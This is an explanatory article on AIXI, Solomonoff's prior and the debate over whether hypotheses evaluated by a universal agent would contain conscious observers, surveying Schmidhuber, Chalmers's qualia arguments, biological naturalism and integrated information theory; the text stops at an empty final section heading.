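# Conscious observers inside the world-models of universal agents such as AIXI

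## How AIXI models the world

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that learns about an unknown world and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter first described it in 2000. In place of beliefs, AIXI has a weighted collection of every computer program that could be producing its observations, with shorter programs given more weight. Many of these programs are trivial, such as one that repeats the same image forever. Others compute the history of an entire universe, and some of those universes would have inhabitants. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether the inhabitants would have experiences, whether AIXI contains them at all, and what would follow morally if it did. Much of the disagreement depends on details of AIXI's definition.

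### Programs and their lengths

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on tapes, and no limit on memory or running time. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can take a description of any other Turing machine as part of their input and do whatever that machine would do. Once one universal machine, U, has been chosen, a program is a string of zeros and ones on U's input tape, and its length is the number of digits. The theory behind AIXI uses a machine that writes its output in one direction and never erases it, so even a program that runs for ever has a definite output at every step.

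A string is simple if a short program can print it. The length of the shortest such program is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) contrasts a string of one million ones, which a short program can print, with a random string, which has no description shorter than a digit-by-digit copy.

This number depends on the choice of U, but only up to a constant, because a program for one universal machine will run on another if a translator of fixed length is put in front of it. The constant can be large, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, accepts that the choice of machine may matter in practice. Any claim that a certain universe has a short program therefore presupposes a particular U.

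### Solomonoff's prior

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned program length into probability. Suppose someone fills U's input tape with fair coin flips. How likely is U to print an output that begins with a given string x? Any particular program of ten digits comes up with probability 1/2 multiplied by itself ten times, and in general a program of length ℓ comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Adding these up over every program that does the job gives Solomonoff's prior:

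$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here x is the data so far, p is a program, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in digits. The condition U(p) = x* picks out the programs whose output begins with x, where the star stands for any continuation. As *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) spells out, U must also have read all of p and nothing beyond it when it writes the last digit of x. Otherwise the sum would count the same program once for every possible string of unread digits on the end.

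Given x, the predicted probability that y comes next is M(xy)/M(x). This is the total weight of the programs that print x and then y, divided by the total weight of all programs that print x.

Suppose that only three programs, of 10, 12 and 20 bits, match the data so far. Their weights are 1/1,024, 1/4,096 and 1/1,048,576, a ratio of 1,024 to 256 to 1. If the 10-bit program prints a 0 next and the other two print a 1, the predicted probability of a 0 is about 80 percent. If the next bit is in fact a 1, the 10-bit program is refuted and drops out of the sum permanently. The two remaining programs then have 99.6 and 0.4 percent of the remaining weight, a ratio of 256 to 1, because the longer one has eight extra bits and $2^8$ is 256.

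The relative weights of two programs stay the same as long as both fit the data. The 12-bit program already had 256 times the weight of the 20-bit program before the observation. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes AIXI's learning as the elimination of programs that the history has contradicted. However, 256 different 20-bit programs that all predict the same next digit would together have the same weight as the single 12-bit program.

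The same scheme covers worlds that involve chance. Troiani and Murfet distinguish programs that compute a fixed output from programs that sample, which read their code from the tape and then keep reading digits as random bits. A hypothesis that the world tosses fair coins is a sampling program. Its weight halves with each toss in the data, because one more digit on the tape has to match the result. A program that instead lists the results in its code has no advantage, because the list makes it one digit longer for each toss.

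One can also write the sum over probability distributions, giving more complex distributions less weight. Troiani and Murfet note that for sequence prediction the two forms agree up to a constant factor. Both forms give a universal mixture, a weighted sum of the predictions of all computable hypotheses.

Solomonoff proved that such a mixture predicts very well. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) gives a bound for data that follow a fixed computable sequence. The error at each step is 1 minus the probability that the mixture gave to the digit that actually came. Over an infinite run, the squares of these errors add up to at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence. If that program has 12 bits, the total never exceeds 4.2, so almost all of the predictions must be nearly perfect. The theorem covers only predictions, and the data never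 change the relative weights of two programs with identical outputs, however different their computations are.

### From prediction to action

Solomonoff's predictor only receives observations, while AIXI also takes actions, which can affect what it observes next. Hutter models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes its outputs on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a private work tape.

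The exchange goes in cycles. In cycle k the agent takes an action $a_k$, perhaps the movement of a limb, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$, perhaps a camera image, together with a number $r_k$, the reward. Rewards can be rare. In chess the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. A hypothesis is now a program q that takes the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. Hutter puts the whole definition in one line:

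$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's prior with actions added. It adds up the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of every program q that would return exactly the observations and rewards $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$ in response to the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The first k − 1 cycles have already happened, so programs that conflict with them contribute nothing. The square bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle to the last one, m, which is the agent's horizon. To the left of the bracket, "max" and "Σ" alternate up to cycle m. Each "max" picks the best action given what has happened so far, and each "Σ" averages over what the environment might send back. A chess program searches its moves in much the same way,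 but it assumes the worst reply instead of averaging over replies. The "arg max" at the front selects the action with the highest expected total reward, and AIXI takes that action.

The search covers every sequence of actions up to the horizon. With two possible actions and two possible replies, each cycle multiplies the number of branches by four, so ten cycles produce more than a million branches. For each branch, the formula refers to infinitely many programs and to what they would output in response to actions, most of which AIXI never takes.

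Unlikely hypotheses can still determine what AIXI does. In the earlier example, the 12-bit program outweighs the 20-bit program by 256 to 1. Suppose AIXI must make a single irrevocable choice between actions A and B. If the 12-bit program is correct, A brings a reward of 1, once, and B brings nothing. If the 20-bit program is correct, A brings nothing and B brings a reward of 1 in each of the next thousand cycles. The expected reward is 256/257, or just under 1, for A and 1,000/257, or nearly 4, for B. AIXI therefore chooses B, although the 20-bit program has only 0.4 percent of the weight.

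Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments under these weights, though other agents may do better in a particular environment. They add that, if a Turing machine can simulate every physical process, these environments include ones that contain biological intelligences. "Observer" is a neutral word for such inhabitants, meaning a being inside a computed universe that perceives, remembers and acts, whether or not it is conscious. The assumption that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process is widely accepted, but the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that understanding consciousness may require physics that no Turing machine can compute. If he is right, a universe with people like us in it may not be among AIXI's hypotheses.

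### Why no computer can run AIXI

AIXI is uncomputable. No computer program can work out its choices, however much time and memory the computer has.

The first difficulty is computing M(x). A program that has printed half of x and then run for a billion steps without output may print the rest at the next step, or never, and no general method can tell which. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes how a computer can instead run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to a running total whenever a program p finishes printing x. In practice, it would take turns running a few steps of each program, so that every program eventually gets any number of steps, a technique called dovetailing. The total climbs towards M(x) and never passes it, but no one knows at any point how much is missing.

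No program can compute M. If one could, a second program could use it to print, at every step, a digit to which M assigns a probability of at most one half. M would then assign the first t digits a probability of at most $2^{-t}$, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. But because a program prints this sequence, M must assign those digits at least some fixed positive probability, however large t is, which is a contradiction.

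The same argument shows that AIXI itself is not computable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this by supposing that some program computes AIXI's choices. There is then a computable environment that gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first does anything else. In that environment, AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from its own policy. But the environment is also one of AIXI's hypotheses, with a fixed weight, and under that hypothesis deviating brings a high reward. AIXI would therefore have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction. The result holds for every choice of universal machine.

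Hutter wrote in 2009 and again in 2012 that AIXI's actions are limit-computable, meaning that some program gives a series of provisional answers that eventually settle on the right one, though nobody can tell when they have settled. Leike and Hutter withdrew this claim. They showed instead that a limit-computable agent can keep its expected reward within a small margin of the best possible. AIXI itself has to deal with ties, and it is harder to find out that two actions have exactly the same value than to find out which of two unequal values is larger. For an agent with an unlimited future, they also had to change the definition of value, because the original counted rewards only in histories that never end.

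AIXI is, in Hutter's words, "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". Programmers have built computable approximations, one of which learnt to play Pac-Man from scratch, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it has never run and never will. As Genewein and colleagues point out, AIXI's hypotheses are all computable, which means that none of them contains AIXI. Any observers in its world-model are therefore other beings.

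### Consciousness and computation

A being is conscious if it has experience, meaning there is something it is like to be that being. Hardly anyone thinks a thermostat feels the cold it detects. Consciousness in this sense differs from intelligence and from the ability to report on one's own states. People disagree about whether either can exist without experience.

Substrate independence is the claim that a mind can exist in any material organised in the right way. Human minds depend on neurons, but if the claim is true, a mind could also exist in silicon or, in principle, in a vast system of pipes and valves. The claim does not specify what the right organisation is.

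Computational functionalism holds that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness. On this view, a machine running a program that computes everything relevant in a particular brain has whatever experience that brain would have had. One can accept substrate independence and still reject computational functionalism, for example by holding that a mind needs a certain pattern of physical causes, which a computer simulating a brain might lack. Computational functionalism concerns computations that something carries out, so it is far from obvious what it implies about a formula that nothing can compute.

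The dispute over observers in AIXI's world-model is about whether anything inside AIXI's hypotheses is conscious, which is a separate question from whether AIXI itself would be. An agent with no experience might weigh hypotheses full of creatures that suffer, and the reverse is also possible. Hutter leaves the question of AIXI's own consciousness to philosophers of mind. He had earlier compared consciousness in artificial intelligence to the unsettled interpretation of quantum theory, as something of great philosophical interest and no practical importance. In the picture of the two machines, an observer inside a hypothesis would be a pattern on the environment's private work tape, and AIXI's formula takes in only what the environment writes on the tape they share.

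## The view that AIXI's hypotheses are full of conscious observers

On one view, an observer on that private work tape would be as conscious as anyone else, and an agent that weighed every computable hypothesis would bring enormous numbers of such observers into being. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber supplied the underlying picture in 1997, three years before Hutter defined AIXI. Jacob Cannell and Alex Altair, writing on the discussion site LessWrong, later applied similar ideas to AIXI and to Solomonoff's method of prediction. The reasoning comes to four premises and a conclusion:

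1. The universal mixture includes every computable universe.
2. Some computable universes contain observers.
3. Evaluating a hypothesis means computing it.
4. Computing an observer's life is enough for that observer to be conscious.
5. Therefore, evaluating the universal mixture produces conscious observers.

Philosophers have argued for decades about Premise 4, which is computational functionalism applied to a whole life. Premise 3 has received much less attention, although the conclusion depends on it just as much.

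### A program that runs every universe

Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, imagines a "Great Programmer" who runs all possible universes on one big computer. He counts only computable universes as possible. In these, time moves in discrete steps and a finite number of bits describes the state of the universe at each step. The Great Programmer lists every program for a universal Turing machine in alphabetical order. Each program prints a string of symbols, which Schmidhuber reads as the history of a universe. Commas separate each state of the universe from the next, and whatever comes before the first comma is the big bang.

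Some of these programs never stop, so a computer that ran them one after another would get stuck on the first endless one. The Great Programmer dovetails them instead. The first program gets every second step of the computer's time, the next gets every second step of what remains, and so on. The tenth program therefore gets one step in 1,024, and the hundredth gets about one in $10^{30}$, but the computer eventually computes every moment of every computable universe. The inhabitants don't notice the interruptions, because they live on local time and nothing in their universe depends on how long the computer takes or what else it computes in between.

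Other schedules achieve the same result. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) describes one by Bruno Marchal, which alternates between starting new programs and running the earlier ones for another step. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) presents a faster one. It prints each universe as quickly as the fastest program for that universe would on its own, up to a constant factor that does not depend on the universe's size.

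Running every program takes a great deal of time but very little information, because it requires only a list of the programs and a schedule for running them. A program that prints just one typical history has to contain more or less the whole of that history. Schmidhuber's machine uses three symbols, so there are $3^n$ possible histories of length $n$, but fewer than $3^{n-10}$ programs are shorter than $n$ by more than ten symbols. Fewer than one history in 59,049 can therefore be printed by a program that much shorter than itself.

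This all-universes program is computable, so AIXI's mixture can include a version of it. Because a hypothesis has to return AIXI's observations, that version must also specify where those observations are among the program's results. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that without this information the program predicts nothing, and that finding our place in Schmidhuber's collection is as hard as finding the program for our own universe. The all-universes program therefore doesn't make prediction easier for AIXI. Still, anyone who accepts premises 2 and 4 must conclude that running this single hypothesis would eventually produce the observers of every universe in Schmidhuber's collection.

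Schmidhuber says little about whether the inhabitants have experiences. He expects creatures in many universes to have a word for "consciousness" because they find it useful, but says the Great Programmer doesn't need to give such words meaning. However, he also treats life after death as a technical problem, to be solved by recording the connections and synapses of a person's brain and loading them into a computer that runs a virtual paradise. This would be of little use to the person if they had no experiences there, so he seems to take premise 4 for granted.

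### Universes with inhabitants

Premise 1 follows almost directly from AIXI's definition. In Leike and Hutter's version, every environment in the class has a weight above zero, however complex it is. An environment has to return observations and rewards, but it can compute anything else along the way. A contributor to *Solomonoff's solipsism*, an online discussion, gives the example of a hypothesis with simple laws of physics and an eternal universe, which predicts that the stream of images will soon stop because the camera sending them is about to fail. This is a whole-universe hypothesis, a program that computes the history of a universe and then reads the agent's observations off one place in it.

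AIXI discards any hypothesis that conflicts with its data, but this would not eliminate every hypothesis that describes an inhabited universe. If AIXI were in a computable world like ours, the correct hypothesis would be one of these, and no observation would ever refute it.

The premise covers only computable universes, which leaves out any that contain AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes this as a reason to widen the class of hypotheses. The post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that reasoning beings inside a Turing machine cannot compute the universal mixture. Neither restriction excludes beings like us if our physics is computable, since humans cannot compute the mixture either.

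If our physics is computable, premise 2 is also true, because we are the observers it requires. There is also reason to expect observers in much simpler universes. Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), thinks that "quite a lot" of Turing machines simulate universes, since a lawful universe takes very few bits to specify. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules can produce very complicated behaviour, and Xu thinks it likely that agents with preferences would appear somewhere on the grid, partly through evolution. Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) also considers a simple computable universe in which life evolves and then develops a civilisation.

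Xu and Wyeth are interested in whether such agents could manipulate the predictions of anyone who relied on Solomonoff's prior. The agents would need goals and intelligence to do this, but they would not need to feel anything. Both posts therefore support premise 2 but not premise 4.

Most computable universes would have no observers. Schmidhuber notes that learning is possible only where the past is some guide to the future, which excludes the great majority of histories. A history of nothing but commas is perfectly regular, but too simple for anything in it to learn. Premise 2 requires only that some universes are neither too irregular nor too simple for learning.

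### From weighing hypotheses to running them

Cannell's post *Dreams of AIXI* (2010) asks what someone could do with an infinite or nearly infinite computer. One could take all observations made so far and run a weighted search through all programs for those that reproduce them. AIXI is uncomputable, but Cannell points to a time-limited version that a large enough computer could run. He writes that running such a search on an infinite machine would have "the interesting side effect of actually creating all such universes". He then argues that we almost certainly live in a simulation.

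When a reader asked why the search would create anything, Cannell replied that a computer running the exact mathematics of our universe would contain a universe its inhabitants could not distinguish from the original, with galaxies, planets, and people or aliens pondering their own consciousness. He thinks nothing in a formal system is real until the system is computed, which takes matter and energy in the computer's own world. He thinks of minds the same way. If chemicals stopped all activity in a brain, the pattern stored in its synapses would survive, but the person would not be conscious until the activity resumed.

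Cannell therefore claims only that the universes exist if someone runs the search. His argument gives no reason to think they exist otherwise.

Altair reached a similar conclusion from a concern about safety. His *Computation Hazards* (2012) defines a computation hazard as a large negative consequence that may arise merely from doing vast amounts of computation. Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction based on Solomonoff's prior, tests every possible hypothesis, and many of these may be algorithms that describe how people function. Altair writes that such algorithms, if precise enough, may themselves be conscious and suffer. Taken literally, Solomonoff induction would run them because it runs all algorithms. A more modest example he gives is a computer that tries every possible strategy in a game. If the game's rules could encode any computation, the computer would eventually run everything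 too. One reader objected that no physical computer could get anywhere near this, and Altair agreed that the case was mostly of philosophical interest.

Neither Cannell nor Altair argues much for premise 3, but the mathematics gives it some support. The standard way to approximate Solomonoff's prior is a form of dovetailing that keeps a running total of weights. A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, and Leike and Hutter show that the ratio is harder to compute than either total. Estimates of the ratio eventually converge, but no procedure is guaranteed to approach it only from below or only from above. To improve an estimate, the computer has to run more programs for longer. Altair's critic thought the danger imaginary, but also held that no general shortcut could replace running the programs.

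The computer can't easily skip the inhabitants. If one of them waves at the camera that supplies AIXI's observations, the program has to get the wave right. An inhabitant of a distant galaxy may never affect the camera, but a program that applies the same laws everywhere computes that galaxy anyway, and leaving it out would usually take extra instructions. Premise 3 is therefore plausible for anyone who approximates the mixture by this method.

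### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Cannell said he had "more or less assumed" premise 4. The best-known arguments for it come from the philosopher David Chalmers, whose *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) defends the principle of organizational invariance. A system's functional organization consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules that determine how those states depend on earlier states and inputs, and how outputs depend on those states. According to the principle, any system with the same functional organization as a conscious being has the same experiences, whatever its parts are made of, provided that the match is fine enough to fix all the being's behaviour and that both are in corresponding states. Chalmers adds the second condition because a sleeping twin would not share his waking experiences.

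Many people find this hard to believe. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that the population of China could in principle be organised like a brain, and thought it bizarre that this would produce a group mind. Chalmers replies that it seems just as bizarre that a mass of 100 billion neurons produces consciousness, but it does. Since intuition doesn't settle the question, he turns to a thought experiment.

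If the principle is false, there could be a silicon copy of Chalmers, called Robot, that has exactly his functional organization but no experience. Chalmers could be turned into Robot by replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every incoming signal just as the neurons did, until only chips are left. His functional organization would stay the same throughout, and so would his behaviour. Suppose Chalmers is watching a basketball game at the start, seeing bright red and yellow uniforms and feeling a throbbing headache. Robot would end up watching the same game and saying the same things while feeling nothing.

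Experience must disappear somewhere in between. If it disappeared all at once, replacing a single neuron could wipe out an entire field of experience, and swapping the neuron and the chip back and forth could turn it off and on. Chalmers knows of no law of nature with a break like that, and any particular point for it, such as 25 or 50 percent silicon, would be arbitrary.

The alternative is that experience fades. Joe is about halfway along the series. He sees tepid pink where Chalmers sees bright red, hears the shouting crowd as a distant rumble, and feels his headache as only a very mild twinge. But Joe has the same organization as Chalmers, so he exclaims about the vivid uniforms and may well complain about the noise. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about everything he is experiencing. Chalmers thinks such a being is so implausible that we should reject the assumption that led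 to Joe, and concludes that experience does not fade as the chips go in and that Robot is conscious.

The philosopher John Searle had described the process differently, with the patient aware of what is happening. The patient is going blind and wants to cry out that he can see nothing, but he hears his own voice say that there is a red object in front of him. Chalmers answers that nothing in the system could constitute these new, horrified thoughts unless beliefs are independent of everything that happens in the brain. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, when they supported the thought that this was a nice basketball game, and Searle surely does not believe that the chips have thoughts of their own.

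A more common objection is that people sometimes make gross mistakes about their own experience. Some patients who have gone blind, for example, insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients have impaired reasoning, whereas Joe's works as well as anyone's. Block has questioned this reply because Joe's introspection gets everything wrong, which would normally count as a malfunction. Calling Joe healthy because he has the same organization as a healthy person assumes that organization is all that matters. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) finds Block's complaint understandable but would not be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

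Mogensen's own objection is that experience need neither vanish suddenly nor fade. Perhaps consciousness is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and has to be made of brain tissue as water has to be made of H₂O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear whether it still counts as brain activity. Halfway through, there may be no fact of the matter about whether Joe has the original vivid experience, while he definitely has no other. He would then have no faint pink experience to be wrong about. To reject premise 4 this way, a critic must accept two disputed claims: that consciousness can have borderline cases, like baldness, and that it belongs to the brain's activity as a whole. In his 2024 working paper, Mogensen notes that many philosophers, including both Searle and Chalmers, reject the first claim, and he describes the second as the weakest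 part of the reply.

### Switching between two circuits

The argument about fading leaves open whether Robot's experiences are the same as Chalmers's, since Robot might see blue where Chalmers sees red. To rule this out, Chalmers divides the series of replacements into ten stages. If the experience is red at one end and blue at the other, at least one stage must bring a change large enough to notice. Two systems would then differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences.

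Chalmers then imagines the silicon version of that tenth installed in his own head as a backup, with a switch that transfers control between the neurons and the chips. When someone flips the switch while he looks at a red apple, his experience changes from red to blue, or at least to something noticeably different, and the next flip changes it back. But his organization is the same in both positions, so he never mentions the change or even thinks that anything has happened. Chalmers finds this harder to accept than Joe's case, because his experience changes while he is paying attention to it. The same thought experiment would also count against the idea that Robot has no experience at all. Chalmers adds that the molecules in a living brain change constantly while its functions stay the same, so anyone who thinks the apple could change colour unnoticed can't be sure that this isn't already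 happening to them.

Eric Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, does not find the case absurd. He argues that if the rest of the brain receives exactly the same signals in both positions, it is not surprising that introspection misses the difference. A reader defended Chalmers by saying he had never claimed to find a contradiction, only something very hard to believe. Mogensen reports that Chalmers once thought the switching argument was stronger but now prefers the fading argument.

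### From a silicon brain to a computed universe

Chalmers extends his argument from silicon brains, which have a physical chip for every neuron, to observers that are patterns in a computer's memory. He imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who does its job. These people then take over one another's work, keeping written records of every neuron's state, until a single clerk does everything with marks on paper. Chalmers argues that if the marks preserve the brain's causal organization, the experience also survives, though it belongs to the whole system and not to the clerk. A Turing machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape does much the same work as the clerk. Nir Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, notes that Chalmers draws the general conclusion that the right kind of computation will possess a mind.

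An observer inside a dovetailed program would run extremely slowly, with long interruptions. Chalmers concedes that a circuit much slower than a brain could not serve as the backup in his switching thought experiment, so the experiment cannot directly show that speed is irrelevant to experience. One could still run it on a slowed-down brain, and he sees no reason why speed should alter experience if no other feature of the hardware does.

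Chalmers's conclusion does not by itself cover Cannell's infinite machine. Chalmers argues that organization brings experience with it as a matter of natural law, and he leaves open whether this connection could fail in a world with different laws. As far as anyone knows, the laws of our universe do not allow an infinite computer, so to apply the argument to one, Cannell would have to assume that the connection also holds wherever such a computer could exist.

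The replacement arguments also start from a being already known to be conscious, so they apply most directly to a hypothesis that computes our own universe, where every computed person has a living counterpart. For creatures that exist only in the Game of Life, we would also need a reason to think that beings organised like them have experiences.

The way the inhabitants of AIXI's hypotheses talk could be evidence that they are conscious. A recording of someone describing a headache is no evidence that the machine playing it has a headache, because the words came from a person. The inhabitants of a simple hypothesis that describes a whole universe have no humans to copy. Their program contains some laws and a starting state, and if it is short enough, it has no room for speech written in advance. Suppose creatures evolve there, develop language, and begin to argue about what colours are like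 and why seeing them is like anything at all. This talk would have to come from the way they perceive and think. Most of us believe that people talk about experience because they have it, and it would be odd to explain the same talk, with the same kind of origin, differently.

People who think that computed creatures feel nothing can reply that the creatures would say exactly the same things without any experience, because each computed sentence follows from the computed state before it. But neuroscientists expect to explain human speech in the same way, through the activity of neurons, and few people conclude that human speech is no evidence of experience. These critics therefore need to identify something that brains have and computations lack.

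Critics who hold that a computed observer would feel nothing deny premise 4. One of Cannell's readers, for example, argued that there is no experience without the right sort of physical process, however exact the simulation. Those who hold that AIXI describes observers without creating them deny premise 3. They can accept everything Chalmers says about brains and silicon, because they think Hutter's definition only refers to what programs would output, and makes sense even if nothing runs those programs.

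## The view that a computed observer would feel nothing

Those who reject premise 4 think a computer could calculate every event in a universe without anyone in that universe feeling anything. They disagree among themselves about what a brain has that the computation lacks.

### Storms and sums

Searle compared simulated minds to simulated weather. A computer can simulate every drop of a rainstorm, but the room stays dry because the machine only produces numbers that describe rain. He argued that a program that got every neuron right would likewise only produce a description of someone in pain. The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch note in *Consciousness* (2014) that a giant star bends the space-time around it, but a simulation of the star, however accurate, does not bend the space-time around the computer.

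A functionalist can reply that the simulated storm does wet any people the program includes. Their coats get heavy and they run for shelter. Looking for their pain in the computer room would be as much of a mistake as looking for the water there. The fact that the room stays dry therefore proves less than Searle thought, but he could still be right that simulated people feel nothing. Inside the program, getting wet amounts to certain numbers changing in step with others. Searle could agree that being in pain amounts to the same sort of thing there, and argue that this is why nobody in the program feels it.

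Another reply is that simulating some things does produce them. A reader makes this point in *contra anil seth on ai consciousness*, a LessWrong discussion about the neuroscientist Anil Seth. A simulated calculator does add and multiply, because arithmetic only requires getting the right result, whereas a simulated hurricane doesn't get you wet because its rain isn't water.

Much of what the inhabitants of a hypothesis do seems more like calculating than like raining. Suppose one of them multiplies two large numbers on a blackboard, in front of the camera that supplies AIXI's observations. The correct answer would appear in those observations, where anyone could read it and use it, so it is hard to deny that somebody or something worked it out. But this shows only that computed observers can calculate, and perhaps that they can think. To establish premise 4, one must also show that feeling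 pain is more like multiplying than like raining. Another reader in the same discussion agreed about the calculator but had not seen a really compelling argument for that further step. Searle's comparison has a similar weakness, since it assumes that experience is like rain.

### Living things

Biological naturalists can argue that simulating an experience doesn't produce one, just as simulating rain doesn't produce rain, because they hold that consciousness depends on being alive, or at least on having a body made of the right biological material. Anil Seth defends a recent version of this view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He challenges the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks conscious machines are unlikely along current trajectories, but more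 plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

To explain why being alive would matter for consciousness, Seth draws on predictive processing, the theory that a brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects itself when the predictions are wrong. He combines it with the free energy principle, which extends the idea from perception to how organisms stay alive. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes Seth's defence of biological naturalism but thinks this ambitious use of predictive processing is probably a mistake.

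AIXI somewhat supports Godfrey-Smith's doubt. In theory, it predicts better than any organism, yet it isn't alive. If prediction is what connects life with experience, it is hard to see why a program that predicts should have no experience. One of the LessWrong readers similarly argued that anyone who accepts the free energy principle should think language models more likely to be conscious.

Schwitzgebel's *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* argues that biological naturalists don't always make clear which property of animals computers lack, or why it matters. In one version of the view, computers can never function or behave in sophisticated enough ways, because they lack something like a metabolism or the right kind of self-organisation. This version gives no reason to deny that observers in AIXI's hypotheses are conscious. If our physics is computable, one hypothesis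 computes our universe with all its chemistry, and the people in it digest food, repair their cells and do everything else that we do.

A critic of premise 4 therefore needs a stronger version of biological naturalism, in which a computed creature could match a living one in every function and still feel nothing. The obvious defence is that a computed metabolism burns no real food and repairs no real tissue. This is Searle's point about the storm, and it works only if experience depends on the chemistry itself rather than on how the chemistry is organised. Schwitzgebel finds neither version entirely compelling.

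Other replies to Seth question whether consciousness requires life. Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, calls Seth's view indispensable for a balanced science of AI consciousness, but thinks most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* doubts that anyone can set convincing limits on what a conscious system could be made of, citing hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and very simple systems with unexpected abilities.

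Neither reply does much to support premise 4. Perhaps a metal machine that maintained itself could be conscious, but it wouldn't follow that a program describing such a machine is conscious too. The critics might do better to appeal to a physical property that some machines could have and that running a program doesn't provide. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* describes integrated information theory in much this way, as a theory on which consciousness depends on properties that are neither computational nor distinctively biological.

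### What a computer does to itself

Tononi first proposed integrated information theory in 2004. It identifies consciousness with a certain kind of information. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains that this information requires physical, not merely functional, integration. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, who set out version 4.0 of the theory, begin with properties they take every experience to have. From these they infer what a physical system must be like to support experience, then express the requirements mathematically.

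One such property is unity. You see this page as a whole, not as unrelated left and right halves. The theory therefore requires the parts of a conscious system to affect one another so that the whole does something the parts wouldn't do separately.

Suppose there are two lamps, each on or off, and at every tick of a clock each lamp switches to the state the other one was in. If you know the present state of both lamps, you have two bits of information about their next state. If you know only one lamp's state, you learn nothing about what that same lamp will do next, so all of the information belongs to the pair. If each lamp instead stays as it is, the pair still gives you two bits, but each lamp gives you one bit about its own future, so the pair provides no information beyond what the lamps provide separately. The theory's measure of integrated information, written Φ (phi), is a much more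 elaborate version of this comparison between a whole and its parts.

Suppose a computer simulates the lamps that swap states, storing each lamp's state in a memory cell. At every tick, the processor copies the first cell into a spare one, the second into the first, and the spare one into the second. The numbers in the two cells change exactly as the lamps do, but neither cell acts directly on the other. The processor moves the numbers, as it could for any other program. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that the theory is about what a physical system can do to itself, not abstract computation. A computer that works through its instructions one at a time can simulate feedback and integration without having the same causes and effects among its parts.

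Tononi and Koch would therefore judge whether a computer is conscious by examining its physical components, such as transistors, rather than its program. They look for complexes, which are systems that can't be reduced to separate parts by the theory's measure. Each element in a digital circuit receives signals from only a few others and sends signals to only a few, so Tononi and Koch suspected that a computer simulating a brain would break up into many tiny complexes, each with little integrated information and each existing on the very fast timescale of the computer's clock. Any experience in such a machine would belong to these fragments, and nothing in the theory suggests that it would resemble the simulated person's experience.

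Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, including Tononi and Koch, examine this suspicion in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), using systems small enough to analyse. They compare pairs of systems made of simple two-state units. In each pair, one system is a basic stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory, and it simulates the other with full functional equivalence. Applying the theory's rules to both, they find that two systems can be functionally equivalent without having the same experience, whatever the simulated system does. They conclude that, according to the theory, a digital computer could simulate our behaviour without replicating our experience, and that this may hold even if it simulates the neurons in our brains. They say only "possibly" because the last step extrapolates from very small machines.

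The theory allows units larger than transistors, and *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) provides a method for calculating integrated information when a system's units are made up of smaller ones. One might therefore object that we should look at the large groups of memory cells that correspond to simulated neurons, rather than at transistors, since these groups perhaps affect one another as neurons do. But the right units are those that give the system the most integrated information, so a group doesn't count as a unit merely because it matches a neuron in the program.

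### One verdict for every hypothesis

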